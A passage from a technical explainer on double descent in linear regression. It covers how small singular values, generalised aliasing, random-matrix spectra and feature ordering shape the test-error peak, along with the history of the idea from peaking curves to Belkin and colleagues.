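None of the three changes fixes the error and leaves everything else the same. The first, setting a singular value to zero, moves its mode out of the sum and into the null space, so the fit loses that mode's signal as well as its noise. In the two-example case, dropping the second mode changes the error from 2 to −1, because the fitted coefficient is now 0 and the best one is 1. The second change alters the test examples and the third alters the targets, so only the first is available to someone who has to predict real outcomes. Ridge regression works in a similar way to the first.

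Schaeffer and colleagues also made the factors larger. Moving test examples along the v_i with the smallest singular values raised the test error sharply. Moving the training residuals along the matching u_i raised it by a factor of 10 to 1,000. The training error did not change, because least squares fits whatever part of the residual lies along the u's and leaves only the part at right angles to all of them. Someone who tampered with the targets this way could ruin a model's predictions without affecting how well it appeared to fit.

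The authors offer these results only to explain the spike. They explain separately why test error on the life-expectancy data stayed high far beyond the threshold. The sum over modes is usually small there, so they attribute most of the remaining error to the lost signal, −x·Πβ*. That inference is reasonable, but we can't use it to predict which datasets will behave like this one, because we would need to know β*.

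### The residual as missing features

The residual e has no structure in this account. Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2025), in *Generalized aliasing explains double descent and informs model design*, instead treat it as the contribution of features that the model leaves out. They assume that a complete set of features, possibly infinite, would reproduce the targets exactly. The model uses p of them. If Z holds the values of all the others on the training examples, then

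y = Xθ + Zη,

where θ and η are the true coefficients of the included and omitted features. Multiplying by the pseudoinverse gives

β̂ = X⁺Xθ + X⁺Zη.

The matrix X⁺Z, called the generalised aliasing operator after a problem in signal processing, describes how the effects of omitted features end up in the coefficients of included ones. For example, the waves cos(2πx) and cos(10πx) both take the values 1, 0, −1 and 0 at x = 0, 1/4, 1/2 and 3/4. If the true function is the faster wave and the model includes only the slower one, least squares fits the data at these points perfectly by giving the slower wave a coefficient of 1.

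The singular-value formula gives the same answer. The best coefficient for the slower wave is 0, because the two waves are uncorrelated over a full cycle, so the residual equals the data. The single column of X has length √2, and u₁·e is also √2. The error in the coefficient is therefore √2/√2 = 1.

The generalised aliasing decomposition splits the error into three parts, which line up with the terms already derived.

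| Part | Error in the coefficients | Corresponding term | Where it usually dominates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Model insufficiency | η, since the model sets these coefficients to zero | e₀, the new example's own residual | p much smaller than n |
| Generalised aliasing | X⁺Zη | the sum over modes, from X⁺e | p near n |
| Data insufficiency | (I − X⁺X)θ | the signal lost in unseen directions | p much larger than n |

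The match is exact if the product of each omitted feature with each included one averages to zero over the population, which for mean-zero features means they are uncorrelated. Then θ = β* and Zη = e. Otherwise, the best model with p features uses the included features to partly predict the omitted ones, so β* differs from θ and the residual is smaller than Zη.

The papers use the word "bias" differently. Transtrum and colleagues say that model insufficiency roughly corresponds to bias, whereas Hastie and colleagues and Schaeffer and colleagues use the word for the lost signal, which is data insufficiency. Both are part of bias in the classical sense, but as we add features in a fixed order, model insufficiency can only fall, while data insufficiency can only rise or stay the same.

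An advantage of this approach is that moving a feature from Z to X removes its effect from the residual, whereas the noise variance σ² stays the same however many features we include. The approach accommodates random noise less naturally. If two examples have identical features but different targets, no function of those features can reproduce both targets, so the complete set would have to include something that distinguishes the examples.

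We can also study aliasing before collecting any targets, because X⁺Z depends only on the features. The norm of X⁺Z, the largest factor by which it can lengthen a vector, is at most the norm of Z divided by the smallest non-zero singular value of X. In *eGAD! double descent is explained by Generalized Aliasing Decomposition*, Transtrum, Hart and colleagues (2024) calculate this norm for a model with 100 polynomial terms. It became many orders of magnitude larger for randomly chosen training inputs than for specially chosen ones. But the norm is a worst case, so a large value causes large errors only if the omitted coefficients η have a component in the directions that X⁺Z magnifies, which is the same condition as the one on u_i·e.

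A regression can have p = n without a spike in error. The discrete Fourier transform, a standard tool for splitting a signal into waves, is a least-squares fit with as many coefficients as data points. When the points are equally spaced, its columns are at right angles to one another and equally long, so all the singular values are equal and none is small. Transtrum and colleagues show that this result is fragile. They solved the differential equation u″(x) = x by fitting sine waves at 32 points. With equal spacing, the error was lowest at p = n. When they shifted the points slightly at random, the error peaked there instead.

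Calculating X⁺Z requires a list of the omitted features. Nobody could write that list for house prices, but it exists for some physical systems. Transtrum and colleagues' main example is the energy released or absorbed when platinum and copper form an alloy. The model, called a cluster expansion, has a feature for each kind of group of atoms (pairs, triplets, quadruplets and so on), and its coefficients are the strengths of the interactions. There are 2,346 distinct arrangements of the two metals on up to ten atomic sites. The researchers trained the model on 600 of these arrangements and increased the number of features.

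When they put the arrangements and the features in random order, they got ordinary double descent. Test error traced a U, peaked at 600 features and then fell, and the largest models were the most accurate. They then used the order specialists prefer, with pairs before triplets, triplets before quadruplets, and compact groups before extended ones. This curve had several peaks and valleys, and nothing special happened at 600.

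In the specialists' order, the norm of X⁺Z rose and fell almost together with the test error. The authors explain the extra peaks with a theorem about adding features. If a new feature's values on the training examples are not a weighted sum of the existing columns, adding it can't raise the smallest non-zero singular value and usually lowers it. Otherwise, adding it can't lower that value and usually raises it. In random order, the switch from the first case to the second comes at p = n. In the specialists' order, it happened several times before that, and the peaks were at those switches. The energies came from quantum-mechanical calculations, which the authors, according to the preprint, had also smoothed by regression to reduce noise, so the peaks are more plausibly an effect of omitted interactions than of random error.

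The best model in the specialists' order was small, and it was more accurate than the best model in random order. The norm of X⁺Z, calculated without using the energies, also indicated good model sizes at about 50 features and near 300. A group of features between those sizes greatly increased aliasing. The authors suggest moving that group later in the order, which they expect would keep the error low for any model with up to a few hundred features.

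## Why the smallest singular value collapses at the threshold

Each term of the error formula contains a factor 1/s_i, which grows without limit as s_i approaches zero, so the size of the peak depends on how small the singular values get. For randomly drawn examples, the smallest non-zero singular value is usually lowest when there are as many examples as parameters, and it rises as the number of examples moves away from that point in either direction.

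### The last direction

Suppose a model has two features and the first training example is (3, 4). X then has one non-zero singular value, 5, which is the length of the example. The second example, (4, 3), is just as long but points in nearly the same direction. Its component at right angles to the first example has a length of only 1.4, and the singular values become 7 and 1. A third example, (5, 0), raises the smaller one to about 3.2. The smallest non-zero singular value therefore goes from 5 to 1 to 3.2, and is lowest at n = p.

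With one example, the direction (4, −3) is in the null space, and the pseudoinverse solution has no component along it. The second example removes that direction from the null space but varies very little along it, so the pseudoinverse must invert a small singular value. The third example can only add variation along the two existing directions.

With two features, the second example is nearly parallel to the first only by coincidence, but with many features, the last example needed to span the space almost always lies close to the span of the earlier ones, relative to its length. Suppose there are 100 independent features with mean zero and variance one, so that the squared length of an example averages 100. The first 99 examples span every dimension but one. The hundredth varies no more along the missing dimension than along any other, so its new part, the component along that dimension,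 has a squared length that averages only 1. In general, with p features, the new part of the n-th example has an average squared length of p − n + 1.

The smallest singular value of a square matrix is the smallest length that Xb can have when b is a unit vector. If b is at right angles to the first 99 examples, every entry of Xb except the last is zero, and the last is the length of the hundredth example's new part. The smallest singular value therefore can't be larger than that. It is usually much smaller, because any of the 100 examples could have come last. Let d_k be the distance from example k to the span of all the others. As long as the examples are independent,

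Σ 1/s_i² = Σ 1/d_k².

In the two-feature case, both distances are 1.4 and the singular values are 7 and 1, and 2/1.4² equals 1/7² + 1/1². With 100 examples and distances of around 1, the inverse squared distances add up to around 100, and so do the inverse squared singular values. If most of that sum comes from the smallest singular value, that value is around 0.1.

Mattsson, Zachariah and Stoica show how the shrinking new part affects the fit. The residuals change the coefficients by X⁺e. While n < p, adding an example x with residual e_new increases ‖X⁺e‖² by

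(x·X⁺e − e_new)² / ‖Πx‖²,

where Π projects onto the null space of the earlier examples. The denominator is the squared length of the new part of x, which falls from about 100 for the first example to about 1 for the last. The same mismatch in the numerator therefore does about 100 times as much damage at the end. This part of the error can't decrease before n = p. X⁺e is the shortest solution of Xb = e, and each new equation leaves fewer solutions to choose from.

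### How the singular values spread out

Random matrix theory gives the whole range of singular values for large matrices. The eigenvalues of XᵀX/n are s_i²/n, the variances of the training examples along the directions v_i. Suppose that the features are independent, with mean zero and variance one, so that the true variance is 1 in every direction. If n and p grow with their ratio γ = p/n fixed below 1, the eigenvalues fill the interval from

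(1 − √γ)² to (1 + √γ)².

This is the Marchenko-Pastur law. The density of eigenvalues at a point t between the interval's two ends, a and b, is √((b − t)(t − a)) / (2πγt).

For γ above 1, p − n of the eigenvalues are zero. The others lie between the same two expressions, because XᵀX and XXᵀ have the same non-zero eigenvalues. The condition number in the last column is the largest singular value divided by the smallest non-zero one.

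| γ = p/n | Lowest non-zero eigenvalue | Highest eigenvalue | Condition number of X |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 0.47 | 1.73 | 1.9 |
| 0.5 | 0.086 | 2.91 | 5.8 |
| 0.9 | 0.0026 | 3.80 | 38 |
| 1 | 0 | 4 | no limit |
| 2 | 0.17 | 5.83 | 5.8 |
| 10 | 4.7 | 17.3 | 1.9 |

Even with twice as many examples as features, the training data have less than a tenth of the true variance in some direction. At γ = 0.9, they have less than three thousandths. These directions are ordinary in the population. The smallest singular value corresponds to whichever direction the sample happens to cover worst, and with many features there are many candidates.

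The smallest nonzero singular value recovers above γ = 1 because a few random vectors in a space of many dimensions are nearly at right angles to one another, so each example has a direction almost to itself. The only directions along which the examples vary little are in the null space, which the pseudoinverse leaves out.

The law doesn't require normally distributed features. According to Rudelson and Vershynin's survey *Non-asymptotic theory of random matrices* (2010), it holds for any independent, identically distributed entries with mean zero and variance one. The smallest and largest singular values converge to the ends of the interval only if the entries also have a finite fourth moment, which rules out distributions with very frequent extreme values.

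When the entries are normal, we can also bound the singular values at finite sizes. They all lie between √n − √p − t and √n + √p + t with probability at least 1 − 2exp(−t²/2). With 1,000 examples, 500 features and t = 4, they all lie between about 5 and 58 with probability above 99.9%.

### Square matrices

At p = n the lower end of the interval is zero, but a random square matrix with normal entries almost never has a singular value of exactly zero. John von Neumann and Herman Goldstine, who used random matrices to test methods for solving equations on early computers, predicted that the smallest singular value would be of order 1/√n. Alan Edelman and Stanisław Szarek later proved this for normal entries. Edelman's result, as Rudelson and Vershynin state it, is that for large n the probability of a smallest singular value below ε/√n approaches

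1 − exp(−ε − ε²/2).

Setting this probability to one half gives a median of about 0.54/√n. For 100 examples and 100 features, the median is about 0.054. The largest singular value is about 2√n = 20, so the condition number is typically around 370. The condition number grows in proportion to n, because the largest singular value grows like √n while the smallest shrinks like 1/√n.

Collecting another 100 examples would raise the smallest singular value to about √200 − √100 ≈ 4.1. That is 76 times the median for the square matrix, so the factor 1/s² in the variance would fall almost 6,000-fold.

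The condition number limits how much solving for the coefficients can amplify a relative error in the targets. Poggio, Kur and Banburski (2019), in *Double descent in the condition number*, plotted it for random matrices and found a peak at n = p, which they describe as a known but seldom quoted fact. *Conditioning of Random Feature Matrices* (2021) shows peaks in the condition number and the test error at the same model sizes. Its features came from passing the inputs through random weights, so they were not independent of one another.

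The error formula contains the smallest singular value itself. Like Transtrum and colleagues, McKelvey (2023), in *Analysis of Interpolating Regression Models and the Double Descent Phenomenon*, proves that adding features to a full-rank matrix can't raise this value before p = n or lower it afterwards. Past the threshold, a new feature can raise the largest singular value as well as the smallest, so their ratio, the condition number, could rise or fall. *On the effect of noise on fitting linear regression models* (2024) therefore says only that it is likely to fall.

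At p = n, the problem is worse than typical values of the smallest singular value s suggest. For small ε, Edelman's formula gives a probability of about ε that s is below ε/√n, so about one square matrix in ten has s below 0.1/√n, and one in a hundred has s below 0.01/√n. Halving the cutoff halves the probability of falling below it but doubles the value of 1/s there. The values of s between each cutoff and the next therefore add about the same amount to the average of 1/s. Because the cutoff can be halved indefinitely, that average is infinite. The average of 1/s², which enters the variance, is also infinite.

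*Least singular value and condition number of a square random matrix* (Gregoratti and Maran, 2020) proves that the average of 1/s is infinite for every square matrix whose rows are independent draws from the same distribution, however the features within a row depend on one another. The proof works only for square matrices. *Moment bounds for condition numbers and singular values* (2026) gives upper bounds on averages of this kind for normal features when p/n approaches a limit below 1.

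An experiment can average only finitely many runs, so the height of a plotted peak at p = n depends on the number of runs and how extreme the worst one was. The peak's location is therefore more reliable than its height.

### A lower bound for almost any features

Independent features are rare in practice. The powers of x in a polynomial, for example, are all functions of one number. Holzmüller (2020), in *On the Universality of the Double Descent Peak in Ridgeless Regression*, proves that noise causes a peak without that independence ("ridgeless" means that there is no ridge penalty). The bound applies to the variance term of the error, averaged over training sets:

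- at least σ²p/(n + 1 − p) if p ≤ n
- at least σ²n/(p + 1 − n) if p ≥ n

At p = n, both expressions equal σ²n. With 100 examples, the bound is 0.98σ² at 50 parameters, 8.2σ² at 90, 100σ² at 100, and 0.99σ² at 200.

For uncorrelated features of equal variance and p ≥ n, the bound follows from the distances d_k. If we scale each feature to have an average square of 1, the variance is σ² times the sum of 1/d_k². The average of d_k² is p − n + 1, whatever the distribution. The average of a reciprocal is never less than the reciprocal of the average, so each of the n terms averages at least 1/(p − n + 1), and the variance averages at least σ²n/(p − n + 1). Holzmüller shows that other covariances can't bring the variance below this bound.

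The theorem assumes that the examples are independent draws from one population, and makes five further assumptions:

1. The targets have a finite average square.
2. The noise has a variance of at least σ² at essentially every input.
3. The features have a finite average squared length.
4. No feature is a weighted sum of the others across the whole population. (Formally, the matrix of average products of features is invertible.)
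5. X has full rank, meaning rank n or p, whichever is smaller, with probability one.

Holzmüller describes the first and third as standard. The fifth is the most restrictive, but he shows that it holds for polynomial features of inputs with a continuous distribution, for random Fourier features, and for the outputs of random deep networks with smooth activation functions such as tanh. It can fail for the ReLU activation function, which sets negative numbers to zero and leaves positive ones unchanged. If all the weights and inputs happen to be positive, a ReLU network is a linear map, so it can't produce more independent features than it has inputs.

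The result depends on full rank. Holzmüller's counterexample has p features, and each training example has a 1 in one of them, chosen at random, and 0 in the rest. This is the same as sorting the examples into p bins and predicting the average target in each bin. The singular values are the square roots of the numbers of examples in the bins, so a non-zero singular value is never below 1. An empty bin gives a singular value of zero, which the pseudoinverse leaves at zero. With 30 bins and 30 examples, the variance is about 0.49σ², whereas it would be at least 30σ² if the bound applied.

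The bound is nearly exact away from the threshold. For independent standard normal features, the variance is σ²p/(n − 1 − p) when p ≤ n − 2 and σ²n/(p − 1 − n) when p ≥ n + 2. At 50 parameters and 100 examples, the variance is 1.02σ² and the bound is 0.98σ². The variance is infinite at p = n − 1, n and n + 1, but the bound is finite there and so understates the peak. Holzmüller omitted sample sizes of 28 to 32 from a plot for 30 parameters because the estimates there varied too much.

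The theorem shows that better features cannot avoid the peak when targets are noisy, examples are drawn at random, and X has full rank. Holzmüller also trained neural networks to produce 30 features with as little noise-induced error as possible. The results supported his conjecture that spreading the examples evenly over a sphere is best. The bound covers only error caused by noise, so it doesn't rule out avoiding the peak when targets are noiseless.

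### Choosing the sample points

Someone who chooses the training inputs instead of sampling them at random can influence their singular values. McKelvey notes that, for a fixed total of the s_i², the sum of 1/s_i² is smallest when all the singular values are equal. For example, singular values of 7 and 1 give a sum of about 1.02, while 5 and 5, which have the same total of squares, give 0.08.

The discrete Fourier transform, which has equal singular values at p = n, reaches this minimum. With 101 waves and 101 equally spaced points, the variance is σ². If the 101 points are instead drawn independently at random, Holzmüller's bound applies, and the average variance is at least 101σ². The waves are the same in both cases, so the difference comes from where the points are.

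Whether equal spacing prevents the collapse also depends on the features. McKelvey fitted waves to ten equally spaced samples, adding the same 30 waves one at a time in two different orders. The first order began with the ten frequencies 0, 1/10, 2/10 and so on, which gave equal singular values up to p = 10. The second began with 0, 1/30, 2/30 and so on. Waves with such similar frequencies look much alike over ten samples, so the tenth was close to a weighted sum of the first nine. McKelvey then tested predictions halfway between the samples, averaging over 500 noisy datasets. The second order gave a clear peak in error at p = 10, while in the first order the fits to noisy data were about as good as fits to noiseless data.

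Polynomials on equally spaced points are far worse. Trefethen's noiseless fits to tanh(10x) used Chebyshev polynomials, which stay between −1 and 1 on the interval and so avoid needless rounding problems. The fit improved up to about degree 20. Then large oscillations developed between the sample points near the ends of the interval, an effect known since 1901 as the Runge phenomenon. These oscillations caused the error of more than 10⁷ at degree 50, where p = n = 51.

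We can bound the smallest singular value at that degree using a single polynomial. The polynomial of degree 50 that equals 1 at the middle sample point and 0 at the other fifty reaches about 2 × 10¹¹ halfway between the first two points. Since no Chebyshev polynomial exceeds 1 in size there, the absolute values of its 51 Chebyshev coefficients add up to at least 2 × 10¹¹, so the coefficient vector b has length at least 2 × 10¹¹/√51 ≈ 3 × 10¹⁰. But the vector Xb, which contains the polynomial's values at the sample points, has length 1. The smallest singular value is therefore below 4 × 10⁻¹¹. The largest is at least √51 ≈ 7, because one column of X consists entirely of ones.

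Adding polynomials of higher degree can't reduce the smallest singular value any further, which is consistent with the fall in Trefethen's errors past degree 50. Penalising the higher degrees more heavily gave a closer fit. Moving the sample points can also help. Transtrum and colleagues kept aliasing low by sampling at the zeros of a Legendre polynomial, which cluster near the ends of the interval, where the oscillations would otherwise be largest.

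## The test-error curve when all features vary equally

The smallest singular value explains where test error peaks, but the rest of the curve also depends on how much signal each new feature adds to the model and how much of that signal the pseudoinverse loses. *Two models of double descent for weak features* (Belkin, Hsu and Xu, 2020) calculates the whole curve exactly for a simple case in which the features are independent and normally distributed with mean zero and variance one.

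### The exact formula

Suppose that there are D such features, and that the target is a weighted sum of all of them plus normal noise of variance σ². A model uses p of the features and ignores the rest. Since the features are independent, the included ones carry no information about the omitted ones, so the best coefficients β* are simply the true coefficients of the included features. As before, η stands for the true coefficients of the omitted features. To the model, their effects look exactly like noise, so the residual has variance

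τ² = ‖η‖² + σ².

Averaged over training sets of n examples, the test error of the pseudoinverse fit is

- τ²(1 + p/(n − p − 1)) if p ≤ n − 2
- infinite if p is n − 1, n or n + 1
- ‖β*‖²(1 − n/p) + τ²(1 + n/(p − n − 1)) if p ≥ n + 2.

The 1 in the brackets after τ² accounts for the new example's residual, which even β* can't predict. The fraction after it accounts for the variance of the fit, and ‖β*‖²(1 − n/p) is the signal lost in directions the training data don't span. Belkin, Hsu and Xu credit the part of the curve below the threshold to Breiman and Freedman, who derived it in 1983 but considered only models with p ≤ n.

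### Where the terms come from

When the features are independent with variance one, the average squared difference between the predictions of β̂ and β* is just ‖β̂ − β*‖². The error in the coefficients has two parts, X⁺e in the row space of X and −Πβ* in the null space. These are at right angles, so

‖β̂ − β*‖² = ‖Πβ*‖² + ‖X⁺e‖².

When p > n, the row space is an n-dimensional subspace of a p-dimensional space. Rotating independent standard normal features doesn't change their distribution, so this subspace is equally likely to point in any direction. We can therefore treat the subspace as fixed and the direction of β* as random. Each squared coordinate of β* then averages ‖β*‖²/p, and n of the p coordinates lie in the row space, so on average the fit keeps a fraction n/p of the squared length of β* and loses the remaining 1 − n/p.

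Averaging ‖X⁺e‖² over the residual gives τ² times the sum of 1/s_i², which equals the sum of 1/d_k², where d_k is the distance from example k to the span of the others. The other n − 1 examples occupy n − 1 dimensions. In each of the remaining m = p − n + 1 dimensions, example k has an independent standard normal component, so d_k² is a sum of m squared standard normal variables. This is the chi-squared distribution with m degrees of freedom, and its reciprocal averages 1/(m − 2) when m is above 2. Adding up n such terms gives n/(p − n − 1). (Statisticians call XXᵀ a Wishart matrix when the features are normal. The numbers 1/d_k² are the diagonal entries of its inverse, so this step takes the mean of an inverse Wishart matrix.)

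The average is infinite when m is 1 or 2, that is, when p = n or p = n + 1. Near zero, the density of d_k² at a value t is proportional to t^(m/2 − 1), so for these m, values close to zero are common enough to make the average of 1/t infinite.

Below the threshold, we can repeat the calculation with the columns of X in place of its rows. The part of each column orthogonal to the other p − 1 columns lies in a space of n − p + 1 dimensions, so the calculation gives p/(n − p − 1). The fit loses no signal here.

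### Forty examples and a hundred features

Belkin, Hsu and Xu plot the curve for D = 100 available features and n = 40 training examples. The squared coefficients of all 100 features add up to 1, and the noise variance is 1/25. They choose the model's p features at random, so on average it includes p/100 of the signal. The formula splits the test error as follows.

| Features p | New example's residual | Lost signal | Variance | Test error |
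|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.04 | 0 | 0 | 1.04 |
| 20 | 0.84 | 0 | 0.88 | 1.72 |
| 38 | 0.66 | 0 | 25.1 | 25.7 |
| 42 | 0.62 | 0.02 | 24.8 | 25.4 |
| 60 | 0.44 | 0.20 | 0.93 | 1.57 |
| 80 | 0.24 | 0.40 | 0.25 | 0.89 |
| 100 | 0.04 | 0.60 | 0.03 | 0.67 |

This curve has no first descent. The first feature lowers the residual variance from 1.04 to 1.03, but estimating its coefficient from 40 examples adds 0.027, so the model is slightly worse than one that always predicts zero. Each later feature raises the test error by more than the one before, so the best model below the threshold has no features.

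Beyond the threshold, the new example's residual and the lost signal always add up to 0.64. Each added feature moves a hundredth of the signal from the omitted group to the included group, which lowers the residual, but on average the lost signal grows by the same amount. This is because the fit can recover only 40 dimensions of a 100-dimensional signal from 40 examples. The second descent therefore comes entirely from the variance, which falls because the non-zero singular values grow and fewer omitted features act as noise.

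The model with all 100 features has the lowest test error on the curve, 0.67, but β* would achieve 0.04 with the same features. The model predicts better than one that ignores the data, but it still misses 60% of the signal.

Using every feature is best only if the ratio of signal to noise exceeds D/(D − n − 1), which is about 1.7 here. The ratio in this example is 1/0.04 = 25. If the noise variance were 1 instead of 0.04, predicting zero would give a test error of 2 and using all 100 features would give 2.28. There would still be a second descent, but it would end above the error with no features.

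The peak doesn't require noise either. With σ² = 0, the test error at p = 38 would still be 24.2, because the 62 omitted features would still disturb the fit. The second model in the same paper has no noise. It uses random rows (points) and columns (waves) of the discrete Fourier transform matrix, and its error also diverges around p = n because the random selection removes the benefit of equal spacing.

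These averages depend on the total signal, not on how the features share it. Suppose a single feature carried all of it. A random choice of 20 features would include that feature one time in five. The test error would be 0.08 with the feature and 2.13 without it. The average would again be 1.72, although no model would have an error close to that. If all 100 features had equally large coefficients, every choice of 20 would give 1.72. The smooth curve is therefore a good guide to individual models only when many weak features share the signal, which is the situation the paper's title refers to.

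### Adding the most useful features first

Belkin, Hsu and Xu also consider "prescient" selection, which assumes knowledge of which features matter and adds them in descending order of coefficient size instead of at random. In their example, the squared coefficient of the j-th feature is proportional to 1/j², and the other settings stay the same.

The curve is then U-shaped below the threshold. The first feature carries about 61% of the signal, and including it cuts the test error from 1.04 to 0.44. The formula gives a minimum error of about 0.12 at 14 features. After that, the remaining features are too weak to offset the variance they add, and the error climbs to the usual peak at p = n.

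The second descent ends at a test error of 0.67 in both the random and the prescient order, because the order no longer matters when the model includes all 100 features. In the random order, that is the lowest error on the curve, but in the prescient order it is more than five times the lowest error. The claim that the largest model is best therefore depends on having no good way to rank the features. Belkin, Hsu and Xu consider this common in machine learning, in contrast to scientific work in which people design or select each feature carefully. The platinum-copper models of Transtrum and colleagues showed the same contrast with real features.

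### When the model includes every relevant feature

Hastie and colleagues study the same fit as n and p grow together with their ratio γ = p/n fixed. In their simplest case, the model is correctly specified, meaning that it includes every feature that affects the target. They measure only the excess error, which is the test error minus the noise variance σ². If r is the length of β*, the excess error approaches

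- σ²γ/(1 − γ) for γ < 1
- r²(1 − 1/γ) + σ²/(γ − 1) for γ > 1.

These are the limits of the exact formula, with nothing omitted. For n = 40 and p = 100, they give an excess error of 0.627, and adding the noise variance of 0.04 gives 0.67 again. The limits hold whenever the feature entries are independent with mean zero, variance one and slightly more than four finite moments, even if they aren't normal.

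A model that always predicts zero has an excess error of r². Whether the pseudoinverse fit improves on that depends on the signal-to-noise ratio, SNR = r²/σ²:

- Below the threshold, the fit beats predicting zero if γ < SNR/(SNR + 1).
- Above the threshold, it beats predicting zero if SNR > 1 and γ > SNR/(SNR − 1).
- If SNR ≤ 1, the error above the threshold falls steadily towards r² but never gets below it.

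When the SNR is above 1, the second descent ends at γ = √SNR/(√SNR − 1). The excess error there is σ²(2√SNR − 1), its lowest value above the threshold, and it then rises back towards r² as γ increases. For r² = 1 and σ² = 0.04, this minimum is 0.36, at γ = 1.25, and the fit is worse than predicting zero only when γ is between about 0.96 and 1.04.

However, the excess error is also below 0.36 for every γ under 0.9, and at γ = 0.5 it is 0.04. In the correctly specified case, the error falls again above the threshold, but the lowest error always occurs at a γ below the threshold, whatever the SNR, because the excess error goes to zero as γ does.

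The way to reduce γ without changing the problem is to collect more examples, not to remove features. All along this curve, β* has length r and the model is correctly specified, so a point with fewer features describes an easier problem. Dropping features from a given problem would leave out some of the signal, and the formula with η would then apply instead of this curve.

When features are omitted, the lowest error can also occur above the threshold. Hastie and colleagues find that this can happen when SNR > 1 and the omitted features account for enough of the signal, since adding features then reduces what the model misses. The error still eventually rises again as γ grows. Unequal feature variances can also change the comparison with the zero vector. Dereziński, Liang and Mahoney (2020) find in *Exact expressions for double descent and implicit regularization via surrogate random design*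 that when the variances decay rapidly, an underdetermined fit can beat the zero vector even at an SNR of 1.

### Why bias rises and variance falls

For a correctly specified model beyond the threshold, the bias is r²(1 − 1/γ) and the variance is σ²/(γ − 1). The bias rises with γ because the fitted coefficients must lie in the row space, whose n dimensions are a shrinking fraction of the full p.

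The variance falls because a model with more parameters needs a shorter coefficient vector to fit all of the noise in the training targets. This is more surprising, since extra parameters seem to give the model more freedom to follow the noise. The squared length of an example with p features averages p, so the minimum-norm fit can raise the prediction for one training example by 1 with a change in the coefficients whose squared length is only about 1/p. With ten features that is about 0.1, and with a thousand it is about 0.001. This squared length is also the average squared change in the prediction for a new example, so the same noise adds about a hundred times less variance with a thousand features than with ten.

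Hastie and colleagues show that, above the threshold, the average squared length of the coefficient vector β̂ approaches r²/γ + σ²/(γ − 1). Both terms shrink as γ grows, because spreading the fit over more features suppresses both the signal (the first term) and the noise (the second). For very large γ, the model still reproduces every training target exactly but predicts almost zero on new examples, so its excess error approaches r².

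### When more data raise the error

With p fixed, adding examples moves an overparameterised fit towards the peak in test error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (Nakkiran, 2019) analyses this effect for independent normal features of equal variance.

Mattsson and colleagues ran one of their experiments with 1,000 features, r² = 1 and a signal-to-noise ratio of 10. The exact formula gives these averages for σ² = 0.1:

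| Examples n | Lost signal | Variance | Excess error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.90 | 0.01 | 0.91 |
| 500 | 0.50 | 0.10 | 0.60 |
| 684 | 0.32 | 0.22 | 0.53 |
| 900 | 0.10 | 0.91 | 1.01 |
| 990 | 0.01 | 11.0 | 11.0 |
| 1,100 | 0 | 1.01 | 1.01 |
| 2,000 | 0 | 0.10 | 0.10 |

Each new example reveals one more dimension of the signal, which lowers the bias by a constant r²/p = 0.001. It also increases the variance, by an amount that grows from about 0.0001 at 100 examples to about 0.001 at 684 and 0.01 at 900. The error therefore falls up to about 684 examples and rises after that.

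Going from 684 to 900 examples nearly doubles the excess error, and it takes almost 1,190 examples to bring it back down to its level at 684. Someone with 900 examples would therefore do better, on average, to discard 216 of them at random. The extra examples contain useful information, but an exact fit must also reproduce their noise while very few free directions remain. A well-chosen ridge penalty avoids the problem without discarding any examples.

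The rise in variance also depends on how the examples lie relative to one another. When Mattsson and colleagues made the first 1,000 examples orthogonal, the variance still rose until n = p, but much less than with independently drawn examples.

Once n ≥ p, adding training examples can't increase the test error averaged over the noise. A new example x adds xxᵀ to XᵀX, which can't make any singular value of X smaller, so σ² times the sum of 1/s_i² can't rise. The proof assumes that X has full rank and that the noise is uncorrelated with constant variance. A single example with unusually large noise can still make a particular fit worse.

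The results so far concern averages, so they don't show whether the difference would be noticeable between two actual datasets. *Provable More Data Hurt in High Dimensional Least Squares Estimator* (2020) derives the approximate distribution of the error at each sample size. Under certain assumptions, comparing the confidence intervals for a smaller and a larger sample confirms that the larger sample gives a higher error.

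The effect also occurs outside linear regression. OpenAI's *Deep double descent* reports that, for a range of model sizes, more training examples increase the test error of transformers, the type of neural network behind current language models, on a translation task. Fitting more examples takes a larger model, so the peak in test error moves towards larger models and can reach one that was previously well past it.

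### How the curve got its name

Researchers had found the peak by varying the number of examples long before anyone called it double descent. A learning curve plots error against the number of examples, and a feature curve plots error against the number of features. *The Shape of Learning Curves* (2021) uses the older term "peaking" for a maximum in a learning curve and warns against confusing it with peaking in feature curves, although the same instability can produce both. According to *A Survey of Learning Curves with Bad Behavior* (2022), peaking was probably the first abnormality identified in learning curves.

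The early work concerned classification. One can train a classifier by setting the targets to 1 and −1, applying the pseudoinverse and using the sign of the prediction. In *Solving the problem of overfitting of the pseudo-inverse solution for classification learning*, Vallet, Cailton and Refregier (1989) asked why this rule could classify its training examples very well and new ones rather badly. They traced the problem to the spread of the eigenvalues s_i²/n of the training data's covariance matrix. In a companion paper that year, they showed the double descent learning curve in experiments on artificial data, and they also showed that regularisation helps.

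Manfred Opper and colleagues developed the first theory in 1990. They proved that, in particular settings with very many features, the pseudoinverse rule improves as soon as n/p moves away from 1 in either direction. In *Dynamics of Generalization in Linear Perceptrons*, Krogh and Hertz solved a related case in which a linear model learns to imitate another linear model from examples. They found that generalisation became perfect when the number of examples reached the number of inputs, and that training slowed down near that point. Without noise, the excess error in Hastie and colleagues' formula is r²(1 − n/p), which also falls to zero at n = p with no peak.

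Feature curves came later. In 1998, Marina Skurichina and Robert Duin showed that when there are as many features as examples, adding random features can improve the classifier. In 2000, Duin published feature curves on real data that look much like the later double descent curves.

Belkin and colleagues introduced the name in a paper posted in 2018 and published in 2019. They suggested several reasons why earlier researchers might have overlooked the curve. Classical statistics usually worked with a small, fixed set of features. Work on richer models almost always used regularisation, which can hide the peak. People used random Fourier features to approximate a method that needs more computation, and the approximation saves computation only when there are far fewer features than examples. People training neural networks usually stopped as soon as the estimated test error stopped improving.

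*A Brief Prehistory of Double Descent* (Loog, Viering and colleagues, 2020) replied that nobody had overlooked it, and cited the work from Vallet to Duin. This is right for linear models, where both the peak and the improvement on either side had been published by 1990. Loog and colleagues also acknowledge that Belkin and colleagues went significantly further by showing the curve for two-layer neural networks and random forests (averages of many decision trees). The published response is *Reply to Loog et al.: Looking beyond the peaking phenomenon* (2020).

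Some early results also indicate that the peak comes from the pseudoinverse rule, not from linear classifiers in general. In Duin's experiments, the error of a linear support vector machine, which places the boundary between two classes as far as possible from the nearest examples, changed steadily with no peak. Loog and colleagues cite theoretical results from the 1990s that show the same for a closely related classifier.

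## When the data vary more in some directions than others

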